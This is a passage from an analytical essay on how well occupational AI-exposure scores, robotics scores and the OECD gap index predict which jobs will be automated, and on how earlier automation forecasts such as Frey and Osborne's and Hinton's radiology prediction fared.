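The rate varies by type of task. Roodman and Bye found a 7- to 10-fold fall for game puzzles and a 16- to 19-fold fall for mathematics. The fall also slows, from 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year, and notes that running the benchmarks on the leading models has not become cheaper.

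*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline in the posted prices of 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models work through problems at greater length and so use more tokens, the pieces of text that providers charge for. The results differ partly because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index covers the wider market. A firm that wants to automate one fixed task can shop around, so Roodman and Bye's figure may be closer to what it could pay. But neither figure includes the cost of having a person check the result. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article expected the full cost of finished, trustworthy work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

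### Cameras, sensors and robots

None of Roodman and Bye's benchmarks requires a camera, a sensor or a robot. This matters for the bakery because computing is a small part of the system's cost. Under Svanberg and colleagues' assumptions, the computing time for checking ingredients costs about $240 a year. If that cost fell 13-fold, the bakery would save about $220 but still pay $243,000 for maintenance. The researchers point out that the parts of a system that get cheaper fastest soon stop mattering, so the total cost falls only about as fast as the part that gets cheaper most slowly.

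Cheaper AI can reduce the other costs too. If AI writes the software, engineering costs less, and if one general model can do the visual checks of many firms, they share the cost of developing it. This could make the bakery's system affordable much sooner than the 2024 study implied. But the bakery would still need a camera above the flour. Svanberg and colleagues note that cameras don't monitor many of the tasks people do by eye, so there are also no images of those tasks to train a model on.

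Physical equipment has tended to get cheaper far more slowly than AI. Roodman and Bye say that AI prices have fallen 18 times as fast as lithium battery prices. If they are comparing exponential rates, battery prices fell by about 13% a year, which is close to the rate in the slow scenario, where less than half of vision work is worth automating by 2042. Batteries are only one part of a robot, so robot prices may follow a different path. But there is no good reason to apply the 13-fold annual fall in AI prices to machines that people have to build, install and repair.

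The cost view therefore predicts a widening gap between desk work and physical work, even if AI's skills in the two improve equally fast. This gap would help the exposure scores rank the two kinds of work correctly, even though the scores don't measure cost. The exceptions would be physical jobs where the equipment already exists or where one machine replaces many hours of labour. For instance, the building inspector's office could use phones as cheap cameras on every site, but the builder would then choose which joists to photograph.

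## What exposure scores leave unmeasured, and what changes when it is added

Both sides of this debate agree that exposure scores leave out some of the skills that jobs require, but they disagree about how much this matters. People who trust the ranking expect that adding the missing skills would move few occupations up or down. People who hold the bottleneck view think a single missing skill can determine when AI will be able to do a job alone, so a ranking that omits it may be wrong about the occupations where it looks most certain.

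### What the official categories combine

The exposure categories that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in August 2026 combine five of the best-known sets of scores, so the omission in each carries over to the categories. The three theoretical sets are Felten and colleagues' original score, the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and scores that Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang produced by having GPT-3.5 Turbo apply the 2023 rubric to O\*NET tasks. All three are based on AI from mid-2023 or earlier. The two observed sets are newer, but they come from records of Claude and Copilot, so they describe what people do with language models. The bureau acknowledges that none of the five allows for bottlenecks.

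Three of the five sources depend on the same 2023 rubric, so combining them gives less protection against blind spots than five independent sources would. Eloundou and colleagues apply the rubric directly, as do Eisfeldt and colleagues, while Massenkoff and McCrory count Claude use only on tasks rated feasible under it. The bureau then takes the median of the three theoretical ranks. If Felten and colleagues' score puts an occupation at 0.40 and the two sets based on the rubric put it at 0.10 and 0.12, the result is 0.12. Felten and colleagues' score is the only one of the three that includes image recognition in its own right, but it has little influence when the other two agree.

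Tied ranks hide further differences between occupations. The bureau defines an occupation's rank as the share of occupations with a strictly lower score. The 34 occupations in which Eloundou and colleagues found no exposed tasks, including dishwashing, bus repair and pile driving, therefore all get a rank of zero from that source. These ratings don't help a forecaster predict which of those jobs will be automated first. The bureau also filled in 211 missing ranks for 75 occupations by predicting them from the occupation's broad group and from the other sources, which have the same gaps.

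### How seeing and handling drop out

For the 2023 rubric, Eloundou and colleagues told raters to imagine a system that could view, caption and create images but couldn't take in video or read fine detail such as an object's dimensions. Raters used the label E3 for tasks that this system would speed up significantly, such as reading text from PDFs, scanning images or editing pictures. Because the researchers then merged E3 into E2, a task that requires looking at a photograph counts the same as one that requires access to a company's files.

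The building inspector's eight desk tasks gave a score of 0.65 under the middle weighting. Suppose raters decide that AI could do one of the two on-site tasks from photographs. They label it E3, and the score rises to 0.70. The score would also be 0.70 if better office software had made the task possible instead. Nobody can tell from the occupation's score alone how much of it depends on AI being able to see.

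Physical work drops out earlier, at the labelling stage. In one of the rubric's worked examples, factory inspectors and testers adjust, clean or repair products and equipment after finding a defect. The correct label is E0, because more than half of the task needs hands and the model has no "physicality". Eloundou and colleagues themselves labelled the activities that clearly required a lot of physical effort or dexterity, and passed the rest to contracted raters. For the most physical work, a zero therefore means that the work needs a body, whether or not a machine can do it.

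This was a reasonable choice for a study of language models, but it affects the scores a lot. Occupations that people enter through an apprenticeship average 0.04 under the middle weighting, compared with 0.42 for those that need no on-the-job training. Eloundou and colleagues also compared their ratings with the economist Michael Webb's robot score, which measures how much the text of robot patents overlaps with descriptions of each occupation. After allowing for pay and several other measures, occupations at the top of Webb's ranking have human ratings about 0.37 lower than those at the bottom, a large gap given that the average rating is about 0.3. The researchers concluded that manual work was not exposed to language models "for the time being".

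*Who Counts as Exposed?* updates the rubric and uses seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to rate 18,796 pairs of occupation and task. The updated rubric describes an AI that can browse the web, plan and work in office software, and E3 now covers video as well as images. This AI still has no physical sensors or moving parts, so work that needs hands stays at E0.

In some versions of the index, each model first had to split a task into two to five parts and base its label on the part that takes up most of the time. This brings in bottlenecks, though only within a single task. The models also received news reports, research abstracts and facts about the workplace. In the version that the researchers then fitted to records of Claude use, these occupations moved the most:

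| Occupation | 2023 rating | New index |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General paediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |

The drop for paediatricians would make sense if raters had previously overlooked how much of the day paediatricians spend examining children. But the models got the extra information and the new instructions together, so the comparison can't show which made the difference. The drop for court reporters may simply reflect a change in the rubric. The 2023 version gave the imagined worker a laptop with a microphone, while the 2026 version rules out sensors, so a system can't hear the trial it would need to transcribe.

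The researchers also checked their scores against a separate classification of tasks as physical or non-physical. Given a random task of each kind, the 2023 ratings score the non-physical one higher about 82% of the time, and the new versions do so 87% to 92% of the time. That is a good result for an index of what chatbots can do. But the check is a poor test of an automation forecast, because an index that correctly gave high scores to the physical tasks robots can now do would do worse on it.

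### Why the order barely moves

Felten and colleagues' method should be better at showing what a missing skill does, because it scores ten AI applications separately before adding them up. Yet the language-only version that Felten and colleagues published in 2023 has a correlation of 0.979 with the original. The reason becomes clearer if the sum is taken in a different order. Let $s_{ik}$ be the score that occupation $k$ would get from application $i$ alone:

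$$s_{ik} = \frac{\sum_j W_{jk}\, x_{ij}}{\sum_j W_{jk}}, \qquad AIOE_k = \sum_{i=1}^{10} s_{ik}$$

The original score is the sum of ten single-application scores, one of which is for language. If the ten vary by similar amounts and any two of them have the same correlation $r$, the correlation between one of them and the sum is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 9r}{10}}$$

This equals 0.979 when $r$ is about 0.95. The real scores won't fit these assumptions exactly, and $r$ could be lower if the language score varies much more than the others. But the simplest explanation of the 0.979 is that almost all of the ten applications rank occupations in nearly the same order.

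The clerk and the mason from the earlier example show how this can happen. The clerk scores higher than the mason on both language (0.71 to 0.26) and image recognition (0.41 to 0.37), so the clerk ranks first under any positive weights on the two applications. Someone who thinks image recognition will soon improve much faster than language could multiply the weight on image recognition by a hundred without changing the order.

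The mason could overtake only if at least one of the ten applications favoured masons. Two are about playing games, three about images, four about written or spoken language, and one about recognising the instruments in a piece of music. None involves moving an object. Changing the weights can't add a skill that isn't on the list, so the 0.979 isn't evidence about physical skills.

Felten, Raj and Seamans later published a version for image generation alone, which allows a rough check on real data. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, plot it beside the language version and a new score for robotics. They report that AI exposure and robotics exposure move in opposite directions as pay and required education rise. This fits the invented example, in which switching from language to images leaves office work ahead. But the plots show averages for groups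 of occupations, so the ranking of individual jobs could still have changed. Image generation is also a poor stand-in for the inspector's missing skill, because generating a realistic picture of a joist is a different task from noticing a crack in a real one.

### How far the scores disagree

Exposure scores from different methods can be almost unrelated, although two versions of one method agree almost perfectly. When Epoch AI compared several measures occupation by occupation, the two AI-focused measures that matched most closely were an early score by Felten and colleagues and the machine-learning rubric by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, both from 2018. Each explained 8% of the variation in the other, a correlation of about 0.28. The other pairs of AI-focused measures were uncorrelated. Epoch AI did not include the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues because it had no data for them.

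Epoch AI notes that nobody had the data to tell which measures were right, or whether each captured a different part of AI. Newer scores agree more closely. Tomlinson and colleagues' measure and Schaal's difficulty index both correlate above 0.7 with the 2023 ratings, so each shares about half its variation with them. But these measures mostly rate exposure to language models or use language models as raters. Their agreement is good evidence about how desk jobs rank in exposure, but weak evidence about the skills they all leave out.

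The choice of rater can change exposure scores even when the rubric stays the same. In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), the economist Michelle Yin describes a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in which four AI models (GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5) rated the same O\*NET tasks. The share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ranged from 14% to 51% across the models. When Yin and colleagues linked the scores to local employment data, one model's scores predicted job losses in exposed occupations and another's predicted gains.

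The first result might not matter to someone who needs only the ranking, since one model could be giving everything a higher score. The second is more serious, because adding the same amount to every score would not turn predicted losses into gains. The models must therefore also differ in how they score some occupations relative to others.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* traces much of the variation in headline numbers to a decision that no rater makes. Someone has to choose how much credit to give a task that AI could speed up only with further software or with image tools. The 2023 ratings put 41% of tasks in this class, while the new models, in the versions with context, put only 12% to 24% there. The researchers recalculated how many US workers are in occupations with a score above 0.5:

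| Credit for E2 and E3 tasks | 2023 ratings by GPT-4 | New index, not fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| A quarter | 10.5 million | 23.9 million |
| Half (the usual choice) | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Three quarters | 61.5 million | 46.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The count from the 2023 ratings rises more than thirteenfold without any change in the judgements about AI. The researchers call the credit a normative choice that no data can settle. That is true when describing exposure today, but in a forecast the right credit for a visual task depends on when AI will see well enough to do it, and the right credit for a software task depends on when someone will write the software. Using one number for both assumes that the vision and the software will arrive at the same time.

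### A score for robots

Sartor and colleagues filled the gap in Felten and colleagues' list by applying the same method to robots. They had an AI model extract categories from 78 articles, reports and standards, then condensed these into 16 capabilities in eight domains. The capabilities include grasping objects, moving over terrain, seeing the surroundings and sensing force by touch. Another AI model rated, from 0 to 4, how closely each capability is related to each of O\*NET's 52 abilities. It rated each pair 20 times, five times in each of four roles, such as robotics engineer and occupational therapist. The researchers averaged each pair's ratings, divided the averages by four, summed them across the 16 capabilities and weighted the sums by the abilities each occupation needs, as in the original score.

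Each ability can score up to 16. Written comprehension gets 1.06, near vision 4.14 and arm-hand steadiness 6.76. With the invented weights from the earlier example, the clerk's score is

$$\frac{1.06 \times 8 + 4.14 \times 4 + 6.76 \times 1}{13} = 2.4$$

and the mason's is

$$\frac{1.06 \times 2 + 4.14 \times 4 + 6.76 \times 8}{14} = 5.2.$$

The mason is now far ahead, and the order reverses across the economy too. Sartor and colleagues compared their robotics score with Felten and colleagues' language-model score across 22 job families and found a rank correlation of −0.93, meaning the two rankings are almost exact opposites. Construction and extraction is the family most exposed to robotics and least exposed to language models. Telemarketers, who topped the language-model list, rank 772nd of 774 occupations on the robotics score. Pile-driver operators rank first and heavy-truck drivers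 seventh. Five of the top twenty occupations are among the 34 that had no exposed tasks in the 2023 ratings.

The omission also affects some workers more than others. Robotics exposure is highest in low-paid occupations and those that require little education, while language-model exposure rises with pay and education. A government that used only the language-based scores to decide where to offer retraining would overlook many workers whose jobs robots might be able to do.

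To test the scores, Sartor and colleagues had a second AI model rate the individual pairs. Its ratings correlated at 0.81 with the first model's, but the resulting occupation scores correlated at 0.98 because most of the differences cancelled out. Seven people also rated a sample of 50 pairs, and their average ratings correlated at 0.76 with the model's. The people saw a closer relation than the model did in 82% of the pairs, so the researchers advise reading the score only as a ranking. The score also has a rank correlation of 0.79 with Webb's score from robot patents.

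Another check casts doubt on how much the 16 capabilities contribute. Sartor and colleagues replaced all the ratings with a score of one for every physical or psychomotor ability and zero for every other ability. The resulting ranking correlates at 0.93 with the full one. The exceptions are reasonable. Pilots and air traffic controllers rise in the full version because robots also need to track where things are in space, while dancers and fitness trainers fall because stamina has little to do with robotics. For most occupations, though, the full score measures little more than how physical the work is.

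The score is particularly uninformative about perception. When Sartor and colleagues removed visual perception from the list of capabilities, the average occupation moved by 1.2 percentile points. Removing touch as well raised this to 1.3 points, while removing all four kinds of object handling moved it by 11.6. The changes for perception are small because the score is an average to which each capability adds a little, and when one is removed, the others still point to the same physical jobs. A robot that can grasp but can't see would be of little use on most building sites, yet leaving out sight hardly changes the ranking of jobs. Sartor and colleagues acknowledge that their score cannot represent a task that needs several capabilities at once.

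The ratings are also based on the assumption that robots already have all 16 capabilities, so the score is closer to an upper bound on what physical automation could affect and can't show which jobs it could affect soon.

### Adding the two scores together

An obvious remedy for a score that leaves out physical skills is to average it with one that includes them. But because the two orders are almost opposite, they mostly cancel out. Sartor and colleagues express both scores in standard deviations from the average occupation, so it is easy to combine their figures for job families:

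| Job family | Language models | Robotics | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 1.39 | −1.43 | −0.02 |
| Computer and mathematical | 1.45 | −1.11 | 0.17 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.82 | −0.24 | 0.29 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Food preparation and serving | −0.77 | 0.22 | −0.28 |
| Construction and extraction | −1.33 | 1.12 | −0.11 |

Adding the missing skills to the average mostly narrows the gaps between the 22 families rather than correcting their ranking. The gap between the highest and lowest families is 2.78 on the language score and 0.57 on the average of the two scores. Lawyers and construction workers, who are at almost opposite ends of the language score, are less than 0.1 apart on the average.

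Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) reaches a similar result by rating whether existing robots can do each physical task in O\*NET. It finds that they can do about three quarters of them, which take up 34% of all working hours. About 80% of work, measured by time, is exposed to robots or language models, so exposure by itself no longer distinguishes much between jobs.

Robots can do most of the physical tasks counted in the 80% only in limited settings, and they are cheaper than people for just 0.3% of tasks. A job can also count as fully exposed even though no single system can do all of it. If a language model could do the inspector's eight desk tasks and a robot could do the two on-site tasks in a tidy test building, all ten tasks would count as exposed, but the city would still need an inspector for every house that didn't look like the test building.

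Sartor and colleagues' robotics score and Anthropic's index match fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across 774 occupations. They differ most on jobs that involve precise work on people's bodies. Dentists, oral surgeons and optometrists rank high on the robotics score because their work uses abilities related to robotics, but they score near zero on Anthropic's index because nobody has yet demonstrated a robot that can do the work. The gap between the two is more useful to a forecaster than either score, because it identifies jobs that need a physical skill robots still lack.

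### Measuring the shortfall

*The OECD AI exposure measure*, published in 2026 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), instead measures how far AI falls short of what each job requires. Its gap index compares AI's level in nine domains of cognitive, social and physical ability with the level an occupation needs, and a smaller gap means higher exposure. The underlying scales have five levels, the highest being full human equivalence, and the OECD placed current AI between levels 2 and 3 on all of them.

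This produces another order again. Office and administrative support is closest to what AI can do, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. The figures for other groups in Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* look very different from the language-model scores:

| Job family | OECD gap | Language-model exposure |
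|---|---|---|
| Production | 2.0 | −0.80 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 | −0.77 |
| Sales | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Legal | 5.8 | 1.39 |
| Education | 5.8 | 1.02 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 | 0.89 |

Legal work has the second-highest language-model exposure of all 22 job families, but by the OECD's measure it is among the furthest from what AI can do. Production work ranks lower on exposure than on closeness to what AI can do. Both results can be right, because exposure reflects how closely the work relates to what language models do, while the OECD's measure also reflects the level of ability the work requires. A lawyer's work consists largely of language but has to meet a high standard. A packer needs little language, and only at a low level.

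The OECD's ranking of jobs depends heavily on how uneven it considers AI's abilities to be. In an invented example, a lawyer needs level 5 in language and level 1 in handling objects, while a packer needs levels 1 and 3. If AI is at level 3 in language and level 2 in handling, it falls two levels short of the lawyer and one short of the packer, so the packer's job looks closer to automation. If AI is at level 4 in language and level 1 in handling, it falls one level short of the lawyer and two short of the packer, so the lawyer's job looks closer. Putting AI between levels 2 and 3 on every scale makes it look almost equally good at everything. An index built on this flat profile will tend to rank jobs by how demanding they are overall, which may be why food preparation looks so exposed. The scales cover the skills AI lacks, but they are probably too coarse to show how far those skills lag.

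Some independent evidence suggests that legal work is harder for AI than the older scores imply. Mertens and colleagues (2026), whose results Sartor and colleagues reproduce, had experienced workers judge what language models produced on O\*NET tasks. In legal work, 85% of tasks passed an initial screen for whether AI could save time, but the workers accepted only 49.8% of the answers, the lowest rate of any job family. Multiplying the two gives 42%, which moves legal work from second place to tenth. Across all 22 families, however, the results give almost the same ranking as the language-model score, with a correlation of 0.91. Acceptance rates ranged only from about 50% to 69%, while the share of tasks that passed the screen varied fivefold. The ranking therefore depends much more on how much of the work is suited to a language model than on how well the model does it.

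The OECD's scales could also support a test for bottlenecks. The OECD's plan for using them distinguishes occupations for which AI has all the required capabilities, which would allow full automation, from those for which it has only some. A single gap value can't capture this distinction, because the same total could come from falling slightly short on many scales or far short on one. If the bottleneck view is right, two such jobs would be automated at very different dates, because automating the second depends on progress in only one skill.

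### What data would show that the omission matters

The measures that include physical skills clearly change the ranking. Whether they improve it is a separate question, which only data on what firms automate can answer. If the missing skills delay automation, then among occupations with the same language score, those that need more physical skill should be automated later. A simple model would be

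$$Y_k = a + bL_k + cP_k + d\,L_kP_k$$

where $Y_k$ is how much of occupation $k$'s work AI does without a worker, $L_k$ is its language score and $P_k$ is how much physical skill it needs. If the ranking is good enough as it stands, $c$ and $d$ should be close to zero. The bottleneck view predicts a negative $d$, meaning that a high language score leads to less full automation where the job also needs hands or eyes on site.

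Language scores and physical requirements rarely vary independently. If they were as closely related across occupations as language and robotics scores are across job families (a correlation of −0.93), the estimates of $b$ and $c$ in a version without the last term would be about 2.7 times as uncertain as if the two were unrelated. The relation is probably weaker for individual occupations, but we would still learn little from most of them, because jobs such as lawyer and roofer fit almost any theory. The useful cases are jobs that need a lot of both language skill and physical work, such as inspectors, nurses, surgeons and some engineers.

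Researchers could run a narrower test now using usage records. Tasks labelled E2 and E3 both pass the filter in Massenkoff and McCrory's measure, so use of AI on either kind can appear in the data. Merging the two labels would hide a real delay if people took up AI for software-dependent tasks (E2) years before comparable visual ones (E3), but would do little harm if use grew at the same rate for both. The test works only for images that people upload, because chatbot records would not include uses such as a camera system on a factory line.

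Neither the scores nor the filtered records can help with tasks labelled E0, so somebody has to try the work. *Who Counts as Exposed?* proposes having people with experience of the occupations label a random sample of the tasks that raters disagree about. For physical tasks, a label would be weaker evidence than a trial in an ordinary workplace, because robots often succeed only in limited settings.

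Anthropic has begun to compare its index of physical exposure to robots with what happened to workers. Over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more, relative to other jobs, in the jobs that the index rates as more exposed. This suggests that the index contains information about automation that a language score would miss. But because the index describes today's robots, it may partly reflect where engineers had already succeeded in automating work. A fair test would compare a score published before the machines arrived with what happened afterwards.

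## How earlier automation forecasts went wrong

Several automation forecasts were published before the machines arrived and are now old enough to test fairly, unlike recent scores. Each was based on the assumption that machines would gain some skills early and others late. A forecaster can be right about when AI learns to do something and wrong about when employers start using it, so the two predictions need to be checked separately.

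### Rules and routine work

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, proposed a model that many later forecasts started from. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, whether the work was mental, like bookkeeping, or manual, like repetitive assembly. They expected computers to replace people in routine tasks and to make them more productive in non-routine mental work, such as medical diagnosis and legal writing. They expected computers to have little effect on non-routine manual work, such as cleaning and truck driving. Epoch AI notes that the model matched the evidence on demand for labour, but that evidence came from the decades before 2003, so the match doesn't show that the model could forecast.

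In *The New Division of Labor*, Levy and Murnane (2004) found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for turning left across oncoming traffic, because the driver has to take in so much at once. Six years later, Google announced that its cars were driving themselves on public roads. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities.

Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down everything a driver knows, but wrong to think that automating driving required it. Machine learning systems can learn what to do from examples. This gets around Polanyi's paradox, that we "know more than we can tell", which Tolan and colleagues call a previously hard limit to automation. Levy and Murnane's claim that driving would be hard to automate has still held up as a forecast about jobs, since people drive most trucks and taxis more than twenty years after the book came out.

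### Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, accepted that machines could now do a lot of non-routine work, and asked what still held them back. Together with machine-learning researchers, they took 70 occupations and marked each one as fully automatable or not, given enough data and the best equipment of the day. They then trained a statistical model to extend these labels to 702 occupations, using nine variables from O\*NET that stood for three bottlenecks:

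| Bottleneck | Variables | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped or awkward positions | Held outside controlled settings |
| Creative intelligence | Originality, fine arts | Gave way for text, images and music |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others | Gave way for much conversation, held for hands-on care |

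The model gives each occupation a hidden value $f$, which is similar for occupations with similar variables, and converts it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

Frey and Osborne classed occupations with an automation probability above 0.7 as high-risk, and these occupations employed 47% of US workers. They thought these jobs could be automated within perhaps a decade or two, but their model did not include time. A probability of 0.9 means that an occupation resembles the ones the researchers had marked as automatable. It doesn't indicate whether to expect automation in 2020 or 2040.

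Manipulation proved the most lasting bottleneck. Robots can now do most of the physical tasks in O\*NET, but only in limited settings, and they are rarely cheaper than people. It is harder to say whether perception remained a bottleneck, because Frey and Osborne didn't measure it. The three variables they grouped under perception and manipulation all describe hands or posture. Their model would therefore rate a building inspector who needs sharp eyes but little dexterity as easier to automate than their theory implies.

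AI became able to do creative work much sooner than Frey and Osborne expected in "The Future of Employment" (2013). They thought such work would be hard to automate because nobody could state what makes an idea or a picture good clearly enough to program it. Language models and image generators learned from examples instead. In a 2023 experiment with consultants, the assignment on which GPT-4 helped was inventing a product. Forecasters had made the same mistake about driving when they judged a left turn across traffic too hard to program.

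AI has progressed unevenly across the skills grouped under social intelligence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20%. Persuasion is one of the nine variables, and the model achieved it through text alone. Caring for others, another social skill, usually requires physical work, and patients often want a person to do it.

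Erdil traces the error to Frey and Osborne's statement that computers will be relatively productive "when a problem can be specified". They had dropped the rule that machines can do only routine work but kept its underlying assumption that somebody must first specify the problem.

Georgieff and Milanez (2021) found that employment in the occupations Frey and Osborne rated most at risk grew over the following decade, though more slowly than in the low-risk ones. The ranking therefore had some predictive value, but anyone who read the 47% figure as a forecast of job losses was badly wrong.

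Even the information in Frey and Osborne's ranking may have had little to do with AI. Epoch AI describes studies in which workers reported how automated their jobs were. The scores were correlated with increases in reported automation, but they added no information once researchers accounted for basic facts about the job, such as whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of work. This suggests the scores identified jobs exposed to ordinary machinery.

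### From 47% to 9%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different things. They started with a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, and gave each worker the Frey and Osborne score for their occupation. They then estimated how the scores varied with the tasks, and used the result to recalculate every worker's risk. They found that 9% of workers had a risk above 70%.

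Both figures come from the same 70 labels, so the difference between them doesn't reflect a disagreement about technology. Because Arntz and colleagues didn't reassess what machines could do, they inherited the earlier view of which skills machines would acquire sooner and which later.

A large part of the gap comes from counting workers above a fixed threshold. Suppose ten workers share an occupation with a score of 0.75, so all ten count as high-risk. Nine of them also spend time with customers, so the recalculation lowers their risk to 0.65. The high-risk share falls from 100% to 10%, although the average risk falls only from 0.75 to 0.66.

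The 9% fits the slow change in employment better than the 47% does. Arntz and colleagues deserve some credit for that, because they were right that variation within an occupation makes the whole job harder to automate. But they didn't reach their figure through better foresight about AI, and nothing in it indicated that writing and programming would be among the first things to change. Epoch AI reports that broad measures like theirs are associated with lower hiring across the economy, while measures that focus on AI are not, probably because most automation still came from older technologies.

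### Radiology

By 2016, AI's leading skill seemed to be perception. Andrew Ng's table of what AI could do mainly lists systems that turn one input into one simple output, for example by detecting whether a photograph shows a face or transcribing an audio clip. The table leaves out most of what people use AI for today. Ng's accompanying rule of thumb was that if a typical person can do a mental task in under a second, AI can probably automate it now or soon.

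The table described the present, so its omissions are a flaw only if someone uses it as a forecast. Many people did treat descriptions of current AI as forecasts. Erdil points to the book *Prediction Machines*, in which the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argued that AI would make prediction cheap. This described the dominant systems of 2012 to 2019 well, but not the ones that followed.

Tolan and colleagues found that AI research focused heavily on processing images and sound and on learning to move, although tasks that depend on these abilities take up comparatively little working time.

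Radiology looked like an obvious candidate for automation because AI seemed to be best at vision and the job seemed to consist of looking at images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

Hinton was not far off about AI's skill, at least for one kind of image. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published in *The Lancet* the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software first rated how likely each image was to show cancer, and usually one radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones.

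Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial shows that AI can often replace the second reader, but it didn't test whether AI can replace both.

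Hinton was wrong about radiologists' jobs. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, about 48% more than in 2015. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that his prediction had been too broad, that he had meant it to cover only image analysis, and that it was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

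One reason is that radiologists do much more than read images. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals which found that they spent only 36% of their time on it. The rest went on things like supervising scans, teaching, and talking to patients and other doctors. If the 44% saving applied to all the images a radiologist reads, which is generous because screening is unusually repetitive, it would free

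$$0.36 \times 0.44 = 16\%$$

of working time. Hospitals would need only about 19% more radiology work to use that up.

Today's exposure scores mostly measure language ability and miss perception. Hinton made a similar mistake in reverse, since his forecast considered perception and left out nearly everything else in a radiologist's job. Radiology also shows that AI perception doesn't always lag behind its other abilities. However, mammograms are already digital, every clinic takes them from similar angles, and hospitals hold huge archives of old ones with known outcomes. AI has none of these advantages when it examines a joist in a half-built house.

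### What AI researchers expected to come first

Surveys of AI researchers are easier to score because they ask for dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. A milestone counted as feasible once a well-funded lab could reach it within a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023) judged which milestones AI had publicly reached by February 2023. The table gives the median forecast for nine of them, with rough dates for those reached later.

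| Milestone | Forecast | What happened | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not reached by February 2023 | Too early |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | Not reached by the end of 2024 | Too early |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | About 2023 | About right |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | Reached by February 2023 | At least a year too late |
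| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Reached by February 2023 | At least a year too late |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | 2026 | About 2023 | About 3 years too late |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | Reached by February 2023 | At least 3 years too late |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 | 25 years too late |
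| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2059 | 2026 | 33 years too late |

The date for the Putnam contest is that of DeepSeekMath-V2, a Chinese model that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam. The last milestone also requires AI to come up with the theorems, and it is harder to check whether AI can do that than whether it can prove them.

The researchers were too optimistic about robots' manual dexterity, slightly too pessimistic about language and decades too pessimistic about mathematics. They also wrongly expected a robot to fold laundry before software could translate well or write a school essay.

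Two physical milestones are limited evidence. The forecast dates for two others had not yet passed. The researchers expected a two-legged robot to beat the fastest runners over five kilometres by 2028, and AI to do surgery better than people by 2053.

Looking at all 32 milestones is a better test of whether the errors depend on the type of skill. Levermore set the cut-off for the forecasts at five and a half years after the survey. The median researcher gave eight milestones at least an even chance of being feasible by then. AI reached four of them: grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects, sorting long lists, answering simple factual questions and winning at poker. The four it missed were folding laundry and three computer games.

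AI reached six of the 24 milestones that the researchers thought less likely than not. Five of the six involved words or code, and the other was generating video. The errors therefore differed by type of milestone, and Levermore also concludes that text and coding advanced faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

The forecasts for games may not have been wrong. Labs lost interest in some of them, and a milestone nobody attempts can be feasible without anyone noticing. This explanation is less convincing for laundry folding, because several companies had tried to sell folding machines.

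Levermore is kinder to the researchers overall. A standard measure for forecasts like these is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability $p_i$ that a forecaster gives to an event and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything gets 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. When Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, which seems to show that the researchers knew which areas would advance fastest.

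A different comparison makes them look less impressive. AI reached 10 of the 32 milestones. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI except that total, and gave every milestone the same 31% chance, would have scored

$$\frac{10}{32} \times \frac{22}{32} = 0.215.$$

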